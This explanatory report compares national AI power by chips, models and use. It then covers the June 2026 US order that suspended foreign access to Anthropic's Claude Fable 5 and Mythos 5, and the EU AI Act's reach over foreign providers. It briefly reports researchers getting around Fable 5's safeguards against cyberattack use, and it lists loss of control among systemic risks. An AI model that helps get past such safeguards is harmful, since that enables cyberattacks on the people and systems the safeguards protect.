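# The uneven spread of AI power beyond the United States and China

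## What AI power is and how unevenly it is spread

AI power is a state's ability to build, obtain and use artificial intelligence for economic or military ends. There is no agreed way to measure it. Most attempts count what goes into AI: specialised chips, the models that companies train on them, researchers, data, and the people and organisations that put the models to work. The United States leads on most of these counts, China usually comes second, and other states are far behind. The exception is use, since a larger share of people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore than in the United States or China.

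The unevenness matters most between states that could fight each other. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build more weapons. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state with much better AI might find its rival's submarines and missile launchers more easily, or the rival might merely fear that it could. How seriously to take that worry depends partly on the size of the AI gap, which varies with the ingredient being measured.

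### The ingredients

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, gets the most attention, partly because chips are physical goods with prices and customs records. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100 chip from the US company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world had around 20 million of these units in May 2026. One per cent of that, about 200,000 units, is a great deal for a small country, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI, a single American laboratory, had roughly 660,000 at the end of 2025.

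A state that owns few AI chips can still have some control over their production. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain behind the chips into 14 layers and 137 elements. Some of these are chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that those suppliers can stop everyone else. The best-known chokepoint in Europe is held by ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Soumaya Keynes, in The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), argues on such grounds that the EU is much more than a spectator. Dutch machinery output was 43% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, with ASML driving the rise.

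Training produces a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Making them takes researchers as well as chips, and the gap in researchers is narrower than the gap in hardware, though still wide. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) puts the EU's share of the world's top-tier AI researchers at 20% of the US level, compared with 5% for private investment in AI and 79% for research papers.

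Data is the hardest ingredient to count. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, considers it the only part of AI in which Europe can still be sovereign, meaning that Europeans would control how companies store and process it. He is referring to decades of public health records and machine-readable data from European factories (冯, 2026, *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*). Draghi adds that using this data requires large data centres, and that Europe has few of them.

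### The channels

A state that cannot make these things itself can get them from abroad in several ways, which give it very different degrees of control.

A buyer of chips can run them for years and use them for whatever it likes, but the seller's government may block the sale. US export controls require a government licence before the best AI chips may go to foreigners. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for purchases that foreign governments support or arrange in their national interest. These made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, although companies appear to own most of the chips and states few of them, according to Epoch AI. Buyers can also get chips illegally, through smuggling.

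Renting is far cheaper at first. A customer sends questions or tasks over the internet to a model on the provider's computers and pays by the amount of text. The customer needs no chips and can use the frontier model on the day of release, but the provider can see the traffic, set the terms and end the service. Customers can also rent bare computing power and run their own software on it. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that AI chips, unlike missiles, don't have to be kept on hand, because a company can build a data centre in Malaysia and its users can connect from anywhere.

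Some developers publish the weights of their models, which anyone can then download, run and adapt. A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once its weights are published. A ministry can run one on a closed network where no foreigner sees the questions. But the ministry still needs chips to run the model, and many more of them if thousands of officials or soldiers will use it at once. Open-weight models are also usually somewhat weaker than the best models.

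Some ways of copying AI are legal and others are not. Laboratories publish their methods, and researchers take their knowledge to new employers. A developer can train a cheap model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. A spy service can also try to steal a model's weights.

Finally, a state can host a data centre that a foreign company builds and fills with its own chips. The Gulf monarchies have made this their main strategy, with the UAE planning the largest campus. How much the host gains is disputed. Its courts and police have some power over the data centre because it is on the host's soil, but the foreign owner decides who may use the machines. Liu and Turobov record both where a firm has its headquarters and where production takes place. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one.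 Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a firm's headquarters nor its place of production establishes government control.

### Having a technology and using it

All of these channels concern possession. Two political scientists have argued, about different kinds of power, that possession is often the easier half.

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity is how much each unit costs and whether civilian customers share the expense of development. Organisational capital is a military's capacity to change how it recruits, trains, promotes and fights. Horowitz judges it by how much a military experiments, how old its structures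 are, and whether it defines its purpose by a goal or by a particular weapon. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich states adopt it and the established powers stay ahead. A leading military may fail where a newcomer succeeds if the innovation requires deep reorganisation.

Aircraft carriers required both. The Royal Navy pioneered them at the end of the First World War but long used them to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies overtook it by learning to use carriers as their main striking force. In Horowitz's account, states that cannot adopt an innovation have other options, such as allying with a state that can or looking for a cheap way to counter it.

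AI's place in this scheme is unclear because training a frontier model is about as expensive as anything a state could attempt, while adapting an open-weight model to sort drone footage is cheap. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz argued that much would depend on who drives the technology. If civilian companies do, military uses should spread fast and early leads should be short, whereas leaders should keep their advantage for longer if the important systems are purely military. The organisational demand applies in both cases, because a general staff gains little from software if it will not let it change how information is passed and decisions are made.

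Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that when a technology is general-purpose, meaning almost every industry can use it, the state that spreads it most widely through its economy gains the most economic power. The usual view is that a state rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States mechanised more of its manufacturing and became the leading economy. Ding attributes this more to a broad supply of ordinary engineers than to a small number of brilliant scientists. In a 2023 article, Ding applied the idea to China and found a "diffusion deficit", with China ranking much higher on measures of innovation than on measures of how widely its firms adopt new technology.

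If Ding is right, chip ownership today is a weak guide to who will be powerful in twenty years. There are two reasons for caution. First, his cases unfolded over decades, and a lead in AI might matter more if it can become a military or scientific advantage within a year or two. Second, a factory owner who bought an American machine tool in 1890 could keep it whatever Washington decided, whereas a firm that rents an American model depends on continued access. Unlike Ding, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and see only a narrow window for democracies to pull ahead. The disagreement is largely about how quickly a lead in AI becomes power, and whether countries can keep using AI without owning the infrastructure.

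### Chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated on 27 October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate uses customs records from Taiwan, which can show where chips go next because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns bare silicon into a finished component. The American lead is growing. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China held about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but only 10% of compute because its chips were much slower on average.

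The tracker by EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute, whose numbers for the two leaders match Epoch AI's, also gives shares below the top two. The EU's 27 members together have 5.1%, Japan 1.6%, the United Kingdom 1.2%, South Korea 0.4% and Singapore 0.2%. Everyone else shares the remaining 9.6%. That remainder includes the Gulf states and Russia, though Russia's share is probably small because sanctions bar it from buying the best chips legally.

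The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, while China has only about twice as much as the EU, which doesn't fit well with the common picture of two AI superpowers. China's own chip production seems unlikely to change this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Other counts give different figures because they assign compute to countries in different ways. Suppose Microsoft owns a data centre near Frankfurt and rents it to a Japanese carmaker. A count by location assigns the chips to Germany, and a count by ownership assigns them to the United States. A count by customs records assigns them to the country that last declared them as imports, which might be the Netherlands if they came through Rotterdam. None of these counts assigns the chips to Japan, even though a Japanese company uses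 them.

The best-known count by location comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which put about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. But its dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity and depended on what outsiders could learn about each site. China is secretive about its large machines, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures from this kind of data as lower bounds.

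Ownership is easier to establish because big companies report what they buy. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median is roughly 3% of the world's stock, and adding it raises China's share to about 8%, much closer to the customs figure.

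Customs records can also mislead, because people lie on the forms. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the mismatch as a sign of smuggling. Anyone who relied only on Malaysia's records would conclude that the unreported servers were still in Malaysia.

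The American share is above 70% by every method, so it can be treated as reliable. China's is between 5% and 15%. The figures for smaller countries are less reliable, because one large campus or busy port can double them. None of the counts show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. In Europe, even a chip's location is a poor guide to who uses it, because, according to Draghi, most of the data centres now under construction there will serve American technology companies.

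Hosting data centres may change the ranking of countries below the United States and China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of electrical capacity in announced projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031. The UAE's campus accounts for five gigawatts of that total. These projects may not all be built, and the forecast allows for a higher risk that projects of this size fail outside the United States and Europe.

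### Models

China is much closer to the United States in the number of models it produces. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the Japanese bank MUFG and based on Epoch AI's data, shows 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025 and 62 from China. No other entry on the chart reaches ten. Keynes cites a list of the top 64 large language models, only one of which is European.

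This kind of count gives a small model the same weight as a huge one, so it overstates the AI power of countries that make many small models. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* avoids this problem by adding up the compute used to train each model. By that measure, the distribution is even more uneven, with the United States and China together accounting for nearly all of the compute as of August 2026.

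How many months a country trails the frontier may matter more to it than how many models it makes. Researchers measure this lag by counting the months between the first frontier model to reach a given test score and the later model that matched it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. A year earlier, its researchers had put the lag at about a year. It also found that Chinese models, open or not, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. All of these estimates are old by the standards of the field, and they probably understate the lag a little, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. They also cover only released models, not those that laboratories keep for their own use.

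Even with a lag of half a year, any state with enough chips could download a model roughly as good as those the leaders had six months earlier. That model may be nearly as good as a frontier model for writing software or translating documents. But half a year could be decisive in a contest such as breaking into a defended computer network, where each side needs to be better than the other. Only one of the 64 models listed is European, which is too few to calculate a trend. Europe's lag is easier to see in output per person. In 2025, the EU made 0.06 large-scale models per million people and the United States made 0.65.

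### Use

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of AI use. It defines AI diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or an image generator, during the period measured. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts that share at 17.8% worldwide for the first quarter of 2026. The UAE came first with 70.1%, France fifth with 47.8%, and the United States 21st with 31.3%. The gap between richer and poorer countries is widening. The share was 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, where about a third of people have no internet access.

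In the next edition, adoption levels changed more than the rankings did. The edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Adoption rose to 73.3% in the UAE and 18.8% worldwide in the second quarter, the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reported. The United States reached 33.0% and stayed in 21st place, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

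Microsoft bases these figures on telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, rather than on surveys. It then scales them up to whole populations. As a simplified example, suppose that 40% of the people whose computers Microsoft can observe in a country open a chatbot, and that 70% of the country's working-age population is online. If everyone online behaved like the people Microsoft observes, the national figure would be 28%. But they do not all behave alike, and many have only a phone or a computer from another maker, so Microsoft also corrects for the market shares of devices and operating systems. The less of a country's computing Microsoft can observe, the more the result depends on these corrections.

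This method works poorly for Russia. Microsoft lists it among the fifteen fastest-growing countries, with a user share 24.6% larger than in the first half of 2025. But Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in 2022, and the big American AI companies do not offer their services there. Russians who use ChatGPT tend to connect through software that makes them appear to be abroad. Others use assistants from the Russian companies Sber and Yandex. Microsoft does not explain how it adjusts for any of this, so its figure for Russia is less trustworthy than its figure for France. Its figure for China is doubtful for a similar reason, because people there mostly use Chinese products.

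The table shows AI use in the first quarter of 2026 alongside shares of compute. The usage figures come from Microsoft, except Japan's, which comes from IT之家. The compute shares come from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute.

| Economy | Share of world AI compute, 2026 | People aged 15–64 using generative AI | World rank in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 31.3% | 21 |
| China | 9.9% | 30.2% at most | below 25 |
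| Japan | 1.6% | 22.5% | 48 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 42.2% | 8 |
| South Korea | 0.4% | 37.1% | 16 |
| Singapore | 0.2% | 63.4% | 2 |
| France | within the EU's 5.1% | 47.8% | 5 |
| UAE | within the remaining 9.6% | 70.1% | 1 |

Among the six countries with their own compute figure, Singapore has the fewest chips but the highest rate of generative AI use, and the three countries with the most chips have the lowest rates. Country size explains only part of this pattern, which arises partly because the compute column gives national totals while the usage column gives shares of the population. The United States has 58,000 H100-equivalents per million people, about 19 times the EU's 3,100, yet the share of people who use generative AI is 9% higher in the EU.

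The usage figures measure only how many people use AI. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who runs a dozen AI agents all day, though the engineer needs far more chips. The figures also don't measure military use, so a country with many enthusiastic users could still have a general staff that works on paper.

They do show how far a country's use of AI can exceed what it owns when it can rent access. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after the American company OpenAI released GPT-5, which handles Korean much better than its predecessors. Microsoft attributes the rise to the surge in ChatGPT use that followed the release.

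## The US order of June 2026 that shut foreign users out of Claude

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to get a licence before letting any foreigner use the two newest. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. It was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The episode gives some evidence of how much a country risks when it rents AI from abroad.

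### Eighteen days in June

Until then foreign access had been widening. In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, a model called Claude Mythos Preview to help defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Capacity, *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries*, 2026). The company considered the model too dangerous for the general public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries, in industries such as power and healthcare (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). The countries named in the press, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, were all on good terms with Washington. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First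 EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic was also about to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would have been the first EU body in the programme.

On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

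Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From that moment the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

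The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, called the danger grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as narrow and objects to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over it. The company obeyed, and within hours nobody could use either model. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available everywhere.

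Access came back in stages, starting with US institutions. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that these partners were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

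On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when Glasswing's foreign partners could have Mythos 5. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a wide release, and to set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

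### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, faced a milder restriction on the day of the partial exemption. It had planned a normal launch for its GPT-5.6 models, but after it showed them to the government, officials asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners and disclose who they were. The government approved each of the roughly 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI complied in the hope of a broader release within weeks, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the norm, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners".

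*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) says the government "barred" OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly and later lifted the restriction. OpenAI describes it as a request. The difference matters legally, since a request needs no statute and leaves nothing to challenge in court, but the result was the same for a bank in Madrid that wanted the model in June.

### The legal basis

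The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. New rules normally go through a period of public notice and comment, but BIS can avoid that by sending an "is-informed" letter. The letter notifies one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement applies at once. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concern dealings with particular buyers, whereas the one to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

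In these rules, "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any company incorporated outside the United States. A German engineer on a temporary work visa in San Francisco is a foreign person, and if her employer shows her controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to Germany, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis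 for concern about that risk, but finds no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

The treatment of remote access was a larger departure. When an engineer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to check a program for errors, her question and the answer cross the border, but the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud providers built their business on that reading. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. In his letter, Lutnick assumed that BIS already had this power, although Mayer Brown takes the bill as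 a sign that legislators thought it did not.

One of Commerce's two possible replies is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy part of what the model can do. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can slowly reconstruct a rough version of a finished program's source code, yet the regulations do not count giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. If that risk is too small to matter, the risk of distillation probably is too. The comparison is reasonable, though distillation may well be easier than reverse engineering by now.

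Rozenshtein also considers the argument that the model's answers are what is being exported. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and some answers about cyberattacks might meet that definition. But most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with such items. To justify a ban on all use, the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein nonetheless finds the legal authority plausible on its face, more so than Harvard Law Review does.

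Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have a federal court in Washington strike down the order. It dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The judge therefore never decided whether using a model from abroad is an export, and no ruling prevents a future commerce secretary from sending the same letter.

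### Reactions abroad

The European Commission responded within two days. Thomas Regnier, its technology spokesman, agreed that such models raise serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Commission then negotiated with the White House, because Anthropic did not have the authority to restore access itself.

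The British prime minister's office had no more success when it asked for an exception for the UK. It was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this close cooperation did not earn Britain any right to use the model.

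Politicians who agree on little else responded to the order by calling for European control over AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, along with Jordan Bardella and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. French leaders wanted faster support for Mistral, the French model developer.

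Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees with this reading. He allows that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but he sees it as a response to a security problem, not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The sequence of events mostly supports him. Nothing suggests that the US government wanted a concession from France or Britain, and it offered neither of them terms. Still, a company that loses its software is without it whether or not the loss was intended.

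The order did little to hold China back, if Anthropic's tests are right. The company found that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce the results that had alarmed the government, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly on AI policy for the Trump administration, mocked the government for being willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while barring Britain from the best models. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes both. The users with most to lose were in friendly countries, since American AI companies already withheld their services from Russia and people in China mostly use Chinese products.

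### How much the order proves about dependence

The order showed that the US government can cut its allies off from a frontier model in an evening, with no warning and no vote in Congress. It is hard to say how much users lost, but it was probably less than the headlines suggested. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few organisations can have rebuilt their work around it, and those that had could return to Opus 4.8, which they had presumably been using the week before. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a ministry or a hospital lost a model it had relied on for a year, or lost every American model at once.

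It is also unclear what the partners in the 15 countries lost. The Next Web reports that European institutions in Glasswing lost access without notice. But most of those partners had joined to use Mythos Preview, while the letter named Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. So some partners may have kept Mythos Preview throughout.

Fortune (2026) suggested that the government may have been aiming at Anthropic more than at foreigners. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken this explanation, since OpenAI had no such feud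 with the administration, though those limits were also much gentler. The explanation is hardly more comforting for foreign customers, because it would mean that a French company can lose its tools over a dispute between an American firm and the Pentagon that doesn't involve France.

The shutdown hurt Anthropic and its American customers, which probably helped to keep it short. Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and investors now had to consider whether the government might shut off its best product again. American customers lost the models too. Rozenshtein noted on the third day that the administration had reason to settle quickly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. In those weeks Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Donald Trump at the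 G7 summit in France. Trump said afterward that he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. It is hard to tell which of these did most to shorten the shutdown.

Foreign users may not have the same protection next time. The order hurt Americans because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, a practical problem that a company can solve. Greenberg Traurig soon advised businesses to identify which staff were foreign nationals and which internal tools sent requests to restricted models. An AI company that checked passports could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. It would lose its foreign revenue but keep its American customers, and far fewer voters would complain. The exemption of 26 June was already a partial step in this direction, since it restored access for approved American institutions while everyone else waited.

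Judging by the public record, later rules have not made foreign access much more predictable. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter, had set up a way for AI companies and the government to cooperate voluntarily on releasing frontier models. Anthropic's promises and OpenAI's limited launch both built on it. Mayer Brown noted that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know in advance which models might cause concern. But Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complained on 23 July that the United States still had no trusted, standard process for judging the risks of such models. In October Winter-Levy and colleagues wrote that the June restrictions could be the start of a lasting system. If AI progress is fast and the best models stay well ahead of cheap alternatives, they expect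 Washington to restrict access more aggressively and allied governments to lobby for a privileged tier of access.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, sees a disadvantage for the United States in that approach. His CSIS paper *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes how strict controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption pushed foreign buyers towards other suppliers, even when the alternatives were worse. AI buyers can switch faster than satellite buyers could, because they can download an open-weight model. But a user who needs the best model for finding flaws in software has no such substitute while that model is American.

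## The EU's AI Act and its hold over foreign AI companies

In June the United States used its power over American companies to cut off their foreign users. The European Union has few comparable AI companies, but the American ones want its roughly 450 million people as customers. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the first comprehensive law on AI, and it requires companies to follow EU rules if they want to sell there. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) calls the European Commission the world's most prominent regulator of AI.

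### How the Act reaches companies abroad

The main duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI model or system and places it on the EU market, regardless of where the provider's offices and computers are. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there in the course of business, whether for money or free, and the Act's preamble counts access over the internet as well as downloads. Under EU law, a company that lets Germans query a model on a server in Virginia has clearly placed that model on the EU market, although American lawyers could not agree in June whether providing such access was an export.

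A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act also places duties on some firms that sell no AI in Europe. If a recruitment agency in Toronto uses software to rank applicants for a bank in Vienna, the Act applies because the bank uses the ranking in the EU.

This approach is limited in a region that depends on foreign models, because a developer has almost no obligations to the EU for a model it keeps out of Europe, and the Commission cannot order anyone to sell there. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June.

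### Tiers of risk and duties on models

The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, including systems that manipulate people harmfully or score them unfairly. A larger group counts as high-risk, including software that selects job applicants or assesses credit, and AI that keeps a medical device safe. Their makers will have to test and document them and make sure that a human can oversee them. Chatbots must tell users that they are machines, and deepfakes need labels. The Act places no special duties on most other software, such as spam filters. Fines for the worst breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*).

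Legislators originally meant to regulate only such applications. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, they added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act exempts most open-weight developers from the documentation requirements.

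Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. About 9,600 H100 chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could reach that threshold in a month. That is less than 2% of what xAI alone had at the end of 2025, so any laboratory near the frontier will exceed the threshold. Compute is a crude measure of danger because distillation can produce a capable model with much less of it, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

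Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission's list of risks includes nuclear and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how to comply with the Act. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drafted it, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Most leading Western laboratories signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused and called the rules "legally questionable", according to Gulf News. It must still obey the law, but has to find its own way of showing that it complies. Meta was among the companies that agreed in 2026 to a second code, on marking AI-generated content, according to the Australian technology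 magazine Information Age.

### The timetable after the postponement

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models, not yet enforceable |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties; rules on chatbots, deepfakes and marking |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
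| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products |

The last three dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied, and postponed them by 16 months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies, which had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the Omnibus deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. It also says that machinery makers avoided double regulation after the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for them.

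The National Law Review warns against treating the package as a general pause. Legislators did not change the date when enforcement begins for the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They also expanded the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces those rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the office now has sole authority over most systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. Much of the relief therefore went to European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the pressure on foreign model developers stayed the same or grew.

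### The Commission's powers and the escaped agents

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

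Restricting sales would hurt an American laboratory more than most fines, but it would also hurt Europeans. If the Commission took Fable 5 off the market, European companies would lose the same tool they lost in June, this time because of their own authorities. The threat is probably most useful for getting smaller concessions, such as documents or better tests.

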